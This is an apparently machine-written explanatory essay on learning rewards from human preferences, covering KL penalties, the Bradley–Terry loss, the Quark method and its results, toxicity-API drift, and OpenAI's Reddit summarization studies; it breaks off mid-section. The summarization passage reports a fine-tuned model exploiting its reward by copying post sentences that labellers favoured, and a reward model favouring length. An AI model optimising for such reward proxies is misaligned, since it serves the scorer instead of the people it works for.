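# Learning the reward from human preferences in quantile-conditioned fine-tuning of language models

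## Hand-written rewards and rewards learned from human preferences

Quantile-conditioned fine-tuning changes what a language model writes by ranking its own outputs. The model writes many texts, a reward function scores each text, and the training code sorts the texts by score into groups of equal size and labels each group. The model then learns which kind of text goes with which label, and when used, it receives the label of the best group. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), the best-known version of the method, took its rewards from a formula and two existing classifiers, and listed rewards "related to human preferences" among its directions for future work.

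### Policy, reference model and KL penalty

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. It generates text by repeatedly drawing a token and adding it to the end. The user supplies the prompt, x, and the model adds the completion, y. Multiplying the probabilities of the completion's tokens gives the probability of the whole completion, π(y | x), so the model defines a probability distribution over completions for every prompt. People who fine-tune language models (train them further, after the first long training on general text) call this distribution the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a system makes attempts, receives a score for each and shifts towards the attempts that scored well. The score is called the reward, r(x,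 y), and is a single number for a prompt and its completion.

Raising the reward with nothing to hold the policy back tends to ruin the text. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used a sentiment classifier as a reward in one experiment, and they note that unconstrained training on it would lead to incoherent writing. The usual remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning, the reference model π₀, and to charge the policy for moving away from it:

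R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

The average of the logarithm in this expression over the policy's own completions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL penalty is this divergence multiplied by β, which the designer sets. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. The divergence is zero if the policy also gives each 50%, 0.37 if it gives them 90% and 10%, and 0.64 if it gives them 99% and 1%.

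*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason applies only to learned rewards, because a trained network's estimate may be poor on text unlike its training data, while a hand-written formula returns the value its designer defined on any text.

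### Three sources of reward

The simplest source of reward is a formula. To train a model not to repeat itself, Lu and colleagues used a measure of n-gram diversity, where an n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. For n = 2, 3 and 4, they divide the number of different n-grams in the text by the total number, and multiply the three fractions. Counting words as tokens, "I like tea I like tea" has five pairs, three of them different (0.6), four triples, three of them different (0.75), and three runs of four, all different (1), so the reward is 0.45. The calculation is easy to check and needs no human labels. But a string of dictionary words in random order would score close to the maximum of 1, so the formula is useful only while something else keeps the text sensible. ROUGE, the standard formula for summaries, measures how many words and word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary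 that a person wrote.

A designer can also use an existing classifier as the reward. For toxicity, Lu and colleagues used Google's Perspective API, which in their set-up returned a score between 0 (toxic) and 1 (non-toxic). For sentiment, they used a publicly available network trained on a standard set of labelled sentences. Such classifiers also depend on human labels, but people gave those labels for another purpose and on other texts. The fine-tuned model inherits the classifier's faults, and Lu and colleagues warn that their toxicity models have the API's biases and limitations.

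A hand-written reward is a formula or a borrowed classifier that the designer chooses before anyone judges a completion for the task. A learned reward comes from a reward model, a network that researchers fit to people's judgements of completions for that task. A person reads a prompt and two completions and picks the better one. From some thousands of these comparisons, the network learns to predict people's choices, and its output becomes the reward.

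Ziegler and colleagues compared a borrowed classifier with a reward model, both of them networks trained on human labels. They fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue excerpts from books in a positive tone. They fine-tuned one copy against a classifier trained on Amazon product reviews and the other against a reward model fitted to 5,000 human choices among continuations. Human judges preferred the second copy 77% of the time. However, the judges came from the same labelling company as the people whose choices had trained the reward model, and Ziegler and colleagues call that kind of evaluation "perilous". The result is good evidence that the reward model fitted those labellers' preferences better than the classifier did, but weaker evidence that it captured positive tone better.

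### Why "a good summary" resists a formula

Stiennon and colleagues judged a summary by how faithfully it conveys the original post to someone who can read only the summary. A formula for that would have to weigh which facts matter, allow for paraphrase, and penalize an invented fact more than an odd word choice. Counting the words a summary shares with a reference summary does none of this. If the reference is "the trial did not succeed", then "the trial did succeed" shares every word except "not" but reverses the meaning, while "the experiment failed" shares only "the" but keeps it.

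*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) finds that ROUGE agrees well with human judgement about which summarising systems are better overall. But in the 2,500 summaries the paper examines, ROUGE can hardly separate good summaries of a document from mediocre ones. Fine-tuning depends on this distinction, because the reward has to score single completions.

A reward for helpfulness is even harder to write by hand. A helpful answer to a medical question and a helpful reply to a request for a poem have no surface feature in common, and often there is no reference text to compare with. People can still say which of two answers helped them more, but they are less good at scoring how much each one helped. In early trials, Ziegler and colleagues found that labellers struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as absolute scores.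 Researchers therefore usually collect comparisons and use a statistical model to convert them into scores.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

Two people who read the same completions often choose differently, so a model of comparisons has to deal in probabilities. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, familiar from the ranking of sports teams. It gives every item a positive strength p, and the chance that a judge prefers a to b is

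P(a over b) = p(a) / (p(a) + p(b))

An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. A network more naturally produces numbers that can be negative, so one writes each strength as exp(r), where r is the score. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(x, a)) then gives, for two completions of the prompt x,

P(a over b | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, a) − r(x, b)])) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

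where σ is the logistic function, which is 0.5 at zero and climbs towards 1 as the difference grows. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online book on reinforcement learning from human feedback, works through the algebra line by line.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that leads to this curve. Every completion has a fixed true value. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the value of each completion and picks the one with the higher total. The difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution. If the difference follows a normal distribution instead, the result is a slightly different model. Nothing known about annotators requires the logistic version, and Sun and colleagues attribute the preference for it to a better empirical fit and mathematical convenience.

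Fitting the reward model means finding the network weights under which the recorded choices are most probable. If the choices are independent, the probability of all of them is the product of the single probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns a quantity to maximise into a loss to minimise. Each pair contributes

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

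Suppose the network gives two completions the scores 1.2 and 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that a person will prefer the first completion 73% of the time. If the person prefers the first, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the person prefers the second, the loss is −log 0.27 = 1.31. The size of the gradient with respect to the score difference equals the probability the model gave to the completion the person did not choose. It is 0.27 in the first case, where the update widens the gap between the scores, and 0.73 in the second, where the update narrows it. The label that contradicts the scores therefore produces a gradient 2.7 times as large as the label that agrees with them, even if the annotator chose it by mistake.

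In practice, the reward model starts as a language model. Stiennon and colleagues took one already fine-tuned on summaries, added a small layer that outputs a single number, and trained it with this loss. Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to pick the best of four completions rather than the better of two, so their loss has the exponentials of all four scores in the denominator.

A plain table of scores could not replace the network, because a completion in a preference data set typically takes part in only one comparison, which is far too little to fix its score. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a chatbot league in which 130 language models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model, which is enough to estimate each model's strength directly. The network has to score a completion using what it learned from other texts with similar features.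 This also lets it score completions that no person has read, which fine-tuning produces in large numbers.

### What comparisons within a prompt leave open

Add 5 to both scores in the example. They become 6.2 and 5.2, the difference is still 1, and the loss is still 0.31. The amount can be different for every prompt. Write C(x) for any number that depends on the prompt alone:

[r(x, a) + C(x)] − [r(x, b) + C(x)] = r(x, a) − r(x, b)

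C(x) drops out of every pair, so comparisons within prompts cannot determine it, however many there are. They show how much better one summary of a post is than another summary of the same post, but not whether a summary that scores 6 is better than a poem, written for a different prompt, that scores 2. A trained network still outputs a number for each, but the gap between prompts comes from its starting weights, its architecture and whatever carried over from other examples.

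A single score therefore means little on its own, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cautions against reading it as the probability that a response is correct. It advises a separate calibration step where an application needs such a probability. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) relies on the same property in a proof, since it lets a family of reward functions reproduce the true preferences exactly even if the family does not contain the true reward.

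The gap does no harm in ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, at least in theory. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) shows that two rewards have the same best policy if they differ only by a function of the prompt, C(x). That policy gives each completion a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β). Adding C(x) to the reward multiplies this expression by the same factor for every completion of a prompt, so the probabilities stay the same.

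Comparing scores that carry different constants causes problems. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, combined several reward models by taking the median or minimum of their scores. They point out that the median and minimum are meaningless if each model has its own C(x), so they added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls that sum towards zero. This sets the constant by convention, so the scores for a prompt with two excellent completions and those for a prompt with two dreadful ones are both centred near zero.

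Stiennon and colleagues applied a milder correction, shifting every score in the data set by the same amount so that the reference summaries averaged 0. This leaves the gaps between prompts unchanged, and measuring those gaps requires other data. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ratings of single texts, such as toxicity annotations, have no free constant. Sun and colleagues argue for asking people to compare completions of different prompts. The two prompts' constants then no longer cancel, so the labels carry information about them.

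### Quantiles and changes of scale

A quantile is one of the K equal-sized groups made by sorting a set of numbers and dividing the sorted list (statisticians also use the word for the cut points). With five numbers and K = 5, each number is its own group. The table shows two order-preserving changes of scale applied to five invented scores.

| Score r | exp(r) | σ(r) | Quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
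| −2 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.52 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.57 | 3 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.73 | 4 |
| 4 | 54.60 | 0.98 | 5 |

The best completion leads the second best by 3 on the original scale, by about 52 after exponentiation, and by 0.25 after the logistic function. The quantiles in the last column stay the same because they depend only on the order of the scores. Squaring the scores would change the quantiles, since −2 would become 4 and rank above three of the others.

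Sun and colleagues argue on these grounds that a reward model need only get the order right. That is true for sorting into quantiles and for best-of-N (sampling N completions and keeping the one with the highest reward), but not for reinforcement learning with a fixed KL penalty, where doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. A change of scale is also sure to preserve the order only if it treats all scores alike, since different constants for different prompts can reorder a list that mixes prompts.

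Quantile-conditioned fine-tuning uses only the order of the rewards, which human comparisons can provide, so in principle the two should work well together. Lu and colleagues did not establish whether a ranking learned from people can replace the designer's score, or what goes wrong when it does.

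## Quark: training a language model on reward quantiles

Lu and colleagues designed Quark (Quantized Reward Konditioning) to stop GPT-2 from producing toxic text, repetition and unwanted sentiment. They thought it would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to assemble a collection of good examples to train the model on. A scorer that detects the fault is easier to find, but it scores whole texts and doesn't identify which tokens to change. Quark avoids this problem by turning the score into a label that the model receives before it generates text.

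### One round of training

Training starts from a set of prompts and two copies of the same language model. One copy stays frozen as the reference model and the other becomes the policy. The reference model generates completions for the prompts, the reward function scores them, and each prompt goes into a data pool with its completion and score. A designer can also fill the first pool with existing texts.

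The training code then sorts the pool into K reward quantiles. These are pooled quantiles, since the completions of all prompts are ranked together. Each quantile has its own reward token, a new vocabulary entry that has no meaning at first. The code puts the token for a completion's quantile in front of the prompt and trains the policy to make the completion more probable given both. After a number of these updates, the policy explores by writing new completions for every prompt with the top quantile's token in front. The code scores these completions, adds them to the pool, and sorts the pool again.

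The table shows an invented pool with three prompts and K = 3. The reward is a non-toxicity score between 0 and 1. The first sort covers six completions generated by the reference model, and the second adds three that the policy generated during exploration.

| Prompt … completion | Score | Token after first sort | Token after second sort |
|---|---|---|---|
| The referee was … an idiot | 0.15 | 1 | 1 |
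| My neighbour says … you are useless | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| The recipe needs … a cook with a brain | 0.45 | 2 | 1 |
| The referee was … late again | 0.80 | 2 | 2 |
| The referee was … fair to both sides | 0.93 | – | 2 |
| My neighbour says … it may rain | 0.95 | 3 | 2 |
| My neighbour says … hello every morning | 0.96 | – | 3 |
| The recipe needs … more salt | 0.97 | 3 | 3 |
| The recipe needs … two eggs | 0.98 | – | 3 |

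The new completions enter near the top and push older ones down. "It may rain" gets the top token in the first round but not in the second, although its score is still 0.95. The top token therefore marks better and better text as training goes on. No completion about the referee reaches the top group in either sort, so for that prompt the policy has to generalize the meaning of token 3 from the other two prompts.

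After training, the user puts the top token before every prompt. The other tokens still work, and a user who chose token 1 would get the kind of text training was meant to remove. Lu and colleagues suggest erasing the low tokens' embeddings (the learned vectors that represent them in the network) before releasing a model.

### The objective

In the notation of the previous section, with k for the reward token of quantile k, the policy maximises the average of

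log π(y | x, k) − β Σₜ KL( π₀(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(· | x, k, y₍<t₎) )

over quantiles k drawn with equal probability and over pairs (x, y) drawn from quantile k. Here y₍<t₎ is the part of the completion before position t, and the dot stands for all the tokens that could come next.

The first term is the usual objective for training a language model. With β at zero, a large pool and a sufficiently flexible network, the best policy simply reproduces the frequencies in the pool. For the top token in the first round, this means

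π(y | x, K) = π₀(y | x) / P(top | x) if y scores above the cut-off for the top quantile, and 0 otherwise

where P(top | x) is the share of the reference model's completions of x that score above the cut-off. If a fifth of them do, each one becomes five times as probable as before. If only one in a hundred does, each becomes a hundred times as probable. A completion that barely clears the cut-off gains by the same factor as one far above it, and so does a completion that the scorer has overrated.

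The second term is the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues estimated theirs from the tokens the policy sampled. Lu and colleagues compute the divergence exactly at each position, summing over the whole vocabulary, and differentiate it directly, which they think may make training easier. In the sample code in their appendix, the reference model reads the prompt without a reward token, so the penalty pulls the policy towards the same distribution whichever reward token the policy receives.

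The divergence also runs in the opposite direction from the one in the previous section, averaging over the reference model's outputs instead of the policy's. In the earlier example, where the reference model gives two answers 50% each, a policy that gives them 99% and 1% has a divergence of 0.64 in the earlier direction and 1.61 in this one. The penalty is thus especially heavy when the policy nearly rules out something the reference model often writes.

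For the objective as printed, the best next-token distribution at each position is a weighted average of the distribution in the quantile's texts, with weight 1/(1 + β), and the reference model's, with weight β/(1 + β). At β = 0.05, the value used to reduce toxicity, the reference model's weight is a little under 5%. The sample code reverses the direction of the KL divergence because of the order in which it passes the distributions to PyTorch's KL function, and the solution is then no longer a weighted average.

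### Debts to earlier methods

The idea of telling a model how much reward to aim for comes from *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021). They trained a network on a fixed set of recorded behaviour to predict actions from the desired total reward and the states and actions so far. Quark adds exploration and simplifies the setting by treating a whole completion as one action with one reward.

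The reward tokens are based on the control codes of *CTRL* (2019), a language model trained on texts that each began with a code, so that it learned a separate distribution for each code. In Quark, the texts assigned to each token change from round to round.

Quark takes less from proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced this reinforcement learning method, which limits each update by removing the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction. Ziegler and colleagues had combined PPO with a KL penalty towards the reference model, and Lu and colleagues kept only the penalty. PPO also subtracts an estimate of the expected reward, which usually requires a second network. Quark sorts the rewards instead, so it needs no memory for a second network and avoids several settings that Lu and colleagues call "sometimes finicky".

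### Three tasks and their results

| Task | Reward | Model | K | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less toxic text | Perspective API | GPT-2 large | 5 | 0.05 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | Sentiment classifier | GPT-2 large | 5 | 0.05 |
| Less repetition | Diversity formula | GPT-2 base | 8 | 0.01 |

For toxicity, Lu and colleagues trained on 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence beginnings that language models tend to continue offensively. They tested on 10,000 other prompts that were not themselves toxic, generating 25 continuations for each. *Average maximum toxicity* is the highest toxicity score among each prompt's continuations, averaged over all prompts. *Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5. The third measure, perplexity, is higher when a larger version of GPT-2 assigns the text a lower probability,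 and a sharp rise usually means the writing has become less natural.

| Model (2022 results) | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 0.520 | 11.31 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 |

Plain GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for about half of the prompts, while the Quark model did so for one in 29. Quark's margin over PPO is small. Because of limited computing power, Lu and colleagues trained each model once and report no error bars, so another run could have put PPO ahead. The gap was wider on prompts for short stories, which neither method had trained on, with a toxicity probability of 0.018 for Quark and 0.048 for PPO.

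These scores come from the same API that supplied the reward, so they show that training changed what the API measures. Only readers can tell whether the text became less offensive, and Lu and colleagues had three raters judge each of 1,200 pairs of texts. On RealToxicityPrompts, raters found Quark's text less toxic than plain GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. Against PPO, both figures were 12%. Lu and colleagues write that raters found Quark less toxic than every other method on both sets of prompts, but their table shows this tie with PPO and another with a model trained further on non-toxic text. Quark did better than PPO on the story prompts (15% to 8%) and on fluency (28% to 18% on RealToxicityPrompts). The human ratings therefore support a real reduction in toxicity compared with GPT-2, but they show no advantage over PPO in toxicity on the prompts most like the training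 data.

The sentiment results look similar. After negative prompts, the classifier rated 47% of Quark's continuations as positive, compared with 43% of PPO's and none of GPT-2's. Raters also ranked Quark ahead of PPO, calling its text more positive in 16% of comparisons and less positive in 6%.

The reward for avoiding repetition is a formula, and on this task Quark was less effective than unlikelihood training, a loss that directly lowers the probability of repeated tokens. Lu and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles and had it always write the most probable next token, which makes it repeat itself badly. The diversity score rose from 0.04 to 0.35 with Quark, 0.61 with unlikelihood training and 0.67 with both. On a five-point scale for overall quality, people rated the model 1.96 before either method, 2.77 with Quark, 3.00 with unlikelihood training and 3.87 with both.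 When a designer can write a loss that penalizes a fault, that approach is more direct than ranking finished texts. Nobody has such a loss for "helpful" or "a good summary", so a method that needs only a score is more useful there.

### What the ablations show

Lu and colleagues also ran ablations, in which they removed or changed one part of the method at a time and measured the effect on toxicity. The last column below is the number of different token pairs divided by the length of the text, so a low value means the model repeats phrases. The results are from validation prompts, which is why the standard version scores 0.194 here and not 0.196.

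| Version | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Different pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Quark | 0.194 | 0.035 | 12.72 | 0.79 |
| Random tokens in exploration | 0.286 | 0.109 | 12.40 | 0.80 |
| Reference model explores | 0.291 | 0.183 | 12.53 | 0.78 |
| Training on the best quantile only | 0.115 | 0.014 | 21.92 | 0.43 |
| Best quantile only, no reward tokens | 0.263 | 0.146 | 14.19 | 0.73 |
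| No KL penalty | 0.192 | 0.031 | 13.29 | 0.79 |

The policy has to explore with the top token. The probability of a toxic continuation tripled when the policy explored with random tokens, and rose fivefold when the frozen reference model explored instead. The reference model adds only ordinary GPT-2 output to the pool, so training can at most imitate the best of that output. With the top token, the policy samples using what it learned from the last round's best texts, so the gains build on each other. Exploring more often also lowered toxicity for the same number of training steps.

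Quark uses only the top token in the end, but training on the other quantiles helps keep its text fluent and varied. Training on the best quantile alone gave the best result on the reward, cutting average maximum toxicity to 0.115, the lowest figure in the table. But perplexity rose from 12.72 to 21.92, and the number of different pairs fell by almost half. In the idealised formula above, the best policy for the top token does not depend on the other groups, so the damage must come from how training works in practice. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfits, going over a fifth of the texts repeatedly until it reproduces their phrases. Exploration probably makes this worse, since the narrowed policy then writes the texts for the next round.

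One result in the table is hard to explain. Removing the reward token from the version that trains on the best quantile raised toxicity from 0.115 to 0.263, and diversity recovered. This version puts the same token before every training text, so the token carries no information and removing it should make little difference. Lu and colleagues cite the drop in performance as evidence that the tokens are useful, but do not say why it happens.

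Raising the number of quantiles, K, lowered toxicity and slightly worsened the language. The top token stands for the best 20% of the pool when K = 5 and the best 10% when K = 10, so a larger K gives the top group a higher average reward. But a smaller top group is also further from what the reference model usually writes, and it provides fewer texts to learn from.

A larger KL weight β gave lower perplexity and slightly more toxicity, as expected, but the effect at the chosen value is small. Toxicity was 0.192 and perplexity 13.29 without the penalty, against 0.194 and 12.72 with it. This fits the calculation above, in which the reference model has a share of only about 5%. A Quark model probably stays close to ordinary language mainly because it trains on text that it or the reference model wrote, including text in the lower quantiles. Estimating the KL divergence from single tokens, as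 in earlier work, gave worse toxicity and perplexity (13.86) than using no penalty, which Lu and colleagues attribute to noise in the estimate.

### A borrowed scorer that changed and is closing

Lu and colleagues consider inherited bias a particular risk when the reward is a commercial service or a large network that is hard to inspect. The Perspective API is both. It defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion, which is a reasonable standard for a comment section but an odd one for a story. Quark cannot correct such a mismatch because it uses only the ranking.

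The service also changed while researchers were using it. Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, scored the released Quark model again with the version of the API that Google ran in late 2023. Average maximum toxicity fell from 0.196 to 0.148, and the probability of toxicity fell from 0.035 to 0.018. The model was the same, so the apparent improvement of about a quarter in average maximum toxicity came from the change in the API, and it was more than twice the margin by which Quark had beaten PPO.

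Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, found the same drift on a larger scale. When they rescored the prompts of RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, 11,676 counted as toxic, down from 21,744 in the original 2020 scoring. However, 232 prompts moved from non-toxic to toxic. Because prompts crossed the same threshold in both directions, the new version must rank some of them differently. Quark's quantiles depend only on how texts rank, so a Quark model trained on the new scores would have learned from different groups.

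Comparisons between papers are also less reliable. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to rescore old outputs before comparing them with new ones, and to treat old scores as out of date where the outputs are not available. Lu and colleagues copied GPT-2's scores from a 2021 paper, so part of the drop from GPT-2's 0.527 to Quark's 0.196 may be due to changes in the API. They trained the PPO model themselves, which makes that comparison fairer. Abadal Lloret and colleagues, whose method replaces the reward tokens with phrases such as "nontoxic", report 62% less toxicity than PPO. That figure compares their own 2023 score of 0.082 with PPO's 2022 score of 0.218. The reduction is 45% when measured against the Quark model, which they rescored.

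Perspective is still running as of October 2026, but Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it, will keep it active only until 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw accepted requests for access only until February and offers no help with moving to a replacement. The code that Lu and colleagues released for the toxicity task requires a key to the API, so from January 2027 nobody will be able to repeat that training run with its original reward. The trained models remain available, but researchers will have to evaluate them with another scorer. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for the tools that language research and language model evaluation depend on.

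Researchers who train their own reward model can keep its weights and score old and new texts with the same network, though its scores may still be wrong. Lu and colleagues proposed trying rewards related to human preferences, which would require no change to the training loop because it uses the reward function only to score finished texts. Sorting texts from all prompts together is harder to carry over, because it assumes that a score of 0.9 means the same for every prompt, and comparisons within a prompt cannot guarantee this. Abadal Lloret and colleagues switched to per-prompt quantiles when they gave Quark a reward model trained on human preferences.

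## Reddit summaries: a reward learned from comparisons against ROUGE

Reddit users often end a long post with "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") and a summary of a sentence or two. These posts suit research on summarising because ROUGE needs a reference summary, and the poster has already written one. Researchers at OpenAI trained language models on such posts in 2019 and 2020, both times with a reward model fitted to human choices. In the second study they also selected summaries by ROUGE, so people could judge whether ROUGE or the reward model picked better ones.

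### The model that learned to copy

Ziegler and colleagues showed labellers a post with four summaries and asked them to pick the best. According to the instructions, a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and a bad one included information not in the post. While collecting about 60,000 choices, they retrained the reward model 19 times so that it kept up with the changing policy. They ran the same experiment on news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*.

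Labellers preferred the resulting summaries to the reference summaries for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. These figures are suspiciously high for a version of GPT-2, and they arose because the model was mostly copying. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. It copied selectively, usually skipping openings such as "hi" or "hello". But a baseline that copied only the first three sentences of each post beat the reference summaries even more often (97%), and it beat the trained model by 55% to 45%.

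Copying does help keep a summary accurate. When the researchers themselves checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, they found that the post supported every statement in 26 of the copying model's summaries, compared with 8 for a model trained to imitate the reference summaries. This accuracy may explain why training drifted towards copying, but not why labellers preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers looked mainly for copying, because recognising a sentence from the post is much quicker than checking a paraphrase. The instructions did not mention copying. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) states that the models matched the labellers' preferences, "though those preferences did not always match our own".

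As a safeguard, the labelling company mixed in benchmark questions on which trusted labellers had agreed, and removed freelancers who did badly on them. But the benchmark summaries came from the original model, so labellers could tell them apart from the real questions once the policy had changed. The reward model also trained on new labels soon after they arrived, so it could learn from a poor labeller's answers before anyone noticed. When Ziegler and colleagues measured agreement afterwards, two labellers picked the same Reddit summary out of four 46% of the time, two researchers 61%, and a researcher and a labeller only 38%. Guessing would give 25%. Labellers agreed with each other somewhat more than with the researchers, as they would if they shared a shortcut, although the margins of error nearly touch.

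ROUGE would not have shown which model was better. It measures resemblance to the reference summaries, and on the news articles the model that imitated those summaries averaged 31.1, against 28.7 for the copying model. The labellers were rewarding copied sentences, and they preferred the copying model in 80% of comparisons.

### Collecting better comparisons

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that labellers in the earlier project often gave high ratings to summaries the researchers thought were average. Stiennon and colleagues therefore put much of their effort into the labelling. They stopped retraining the reward model continuously and collected comparisons in large batches, which left time to check each batch before using it.

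The researchers also kept in close contact with the labellers, whom they hired through a freelancing platform and two labelling companies. New labellers went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some comparisons, they were told immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on. During the project, labellers could ask questions in a shared chat room, and they sometimes discussed disagreements with the researchers by video call. The researchers dismissed the labellers who performed worst.

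Before seeing the post, the labeller read each summary and wrote down what it seemed to mean. This step exposed ambiguities, because a reader who already knows the story tends to fill in whatever a summary leaves out. The labeller then read the post and compared the two summaries on a nine-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a common pool so that the researchers could compare labellers.

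The final data set has 64,832 comparisons. On one subset, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Agreement ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labellers comparing two outputs of the same trained policy, to about 85%, for the best labellers on the easiest pairs. Taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but most comparisons have only one label because Stiennon and colleagues preferred more comparisons to more reliable ones.

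### The reward model and its summaries

Stiennon and colleagues fitted the reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss in one pass over the comparisons. The result depended on the random starting weights and the order of the data, so they trained several copies and kept the one that best predicted held-out choices. Doubling the number of comparisons raised prediction accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the network raised it by about 1.8. They then trained the policy with PPO and a KL penalty for a million episodes. In each episode, the policy generated one summary and received its reward.

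Labellers preferred the summaries of the smaller trained model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that only imitated reference summaries, the figure was 43%. The larger trained model, with 6.7 billion parameters, did better than either, but both trained models wrote longer summaries than the references, and longer summaries can cover more of the post. After correcting for length, Stiennon and colleagues found that the preference for the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries fell by about five points, to about 65%.

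Labellers also rated individual summaries out of seven. They gave full marks to 45% of the larger model's summaries, 23% of the reference summaries, and 20% of the summaries from a model of the same size trained by imitation. The references are a modest standard, since Reddit users write them casually for other Reddit users. The comparison with the imitation model is more informative because it isolates what the reward model added.

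The trained model also summarised news articles almost as well as a model fine-tuned on news summaries, although its reward model was trained only on comparisons of Reddit summaries. The improvement required thousands of hours of labelling for the training comparisons and, for the larger model, about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). ROUGE takes very little labour or computation once the reference summaries exist.

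### What ROUGE measures

ROUGE-1 (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) counts the words that a summary shares with a reference, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the result by the length of the reference gives recall, the share of the reference that the summary recovers, and dividing it by the length of the summary gives precision. ROUGE emphasises recall by default, as *ROUGE 2.0* (2018) notes, but many papers report a combination of the two.

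Suppose the reference summary is "My roommate stopped paying rent. Should I move out?" It has nine words and, ignoring punctuation, eight pairs of neighbouring words. The table gives the recall of two other summaries.

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| I stopped paying rent. Should my roommate move out? | 9/9 = 1.00 | 5/8 = 0.63 | 6/9 = 0.67 |
| The guy I live with no longer covers his share of the flat. Is it time to leave? | 1/9 = 0.11 | 0/8 = 0.00 | 1/9 = 0.11 |

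The first summary swaps the two people and still gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score. Versions of ROUGE that compare longer word sequences penalize part of the error, but no version raises the second summary's score for telling the story correctly.

Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on this kind of error by reversing the roles of the people in reference summaries and checking which version scored higher. The larger reward model chose the original 97% of the time. But it had also learned to favour longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary by an edit that made it shorter, the model preferred the improved version only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people.

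ROUGE also agreed less with human judgement as the summaries improved. When Stiennon and colleagues compared pairs of summaries from the imitation models, ROUGE scored the labellers' choice higher about 57% of the time. For pairs from the models trained on human feedback, it did so about 50% of the time, no better than chance, while the reward models did so 62% of the time. One plausible reason is that clumsy summaries often miss the content of the reference altogether, which word overlap can detect, but it can't detect most of the differences between two good summaries.

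*Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) found that raising a summariser's reward did not necessarily produce better summaries, and suggested that using ROUGE as both the reward and the evaluation metric amplifies its faults. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* replaced ROUGE with a reward learned from human ratings, and people rated the resulting summaries significantly higher than those of the best earlier systems.

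### Selecting by ROUGE and by reward model

The most direct comparison of the two rewards uses best-of-N. Stiennon and colleagues sampled N summaries of each post from a model trained only by imitation, and asked labellers whether they preferred the highest-scoring one to the reference summary. They did this with ROUGE as the score and with each of several reward models, for values of N up to 2,048. The underlying model stays the same, so any difference comes from the score used for selection. A larger N means stronger optimisation, because the highest-scoring summary is chosen from more candidates.

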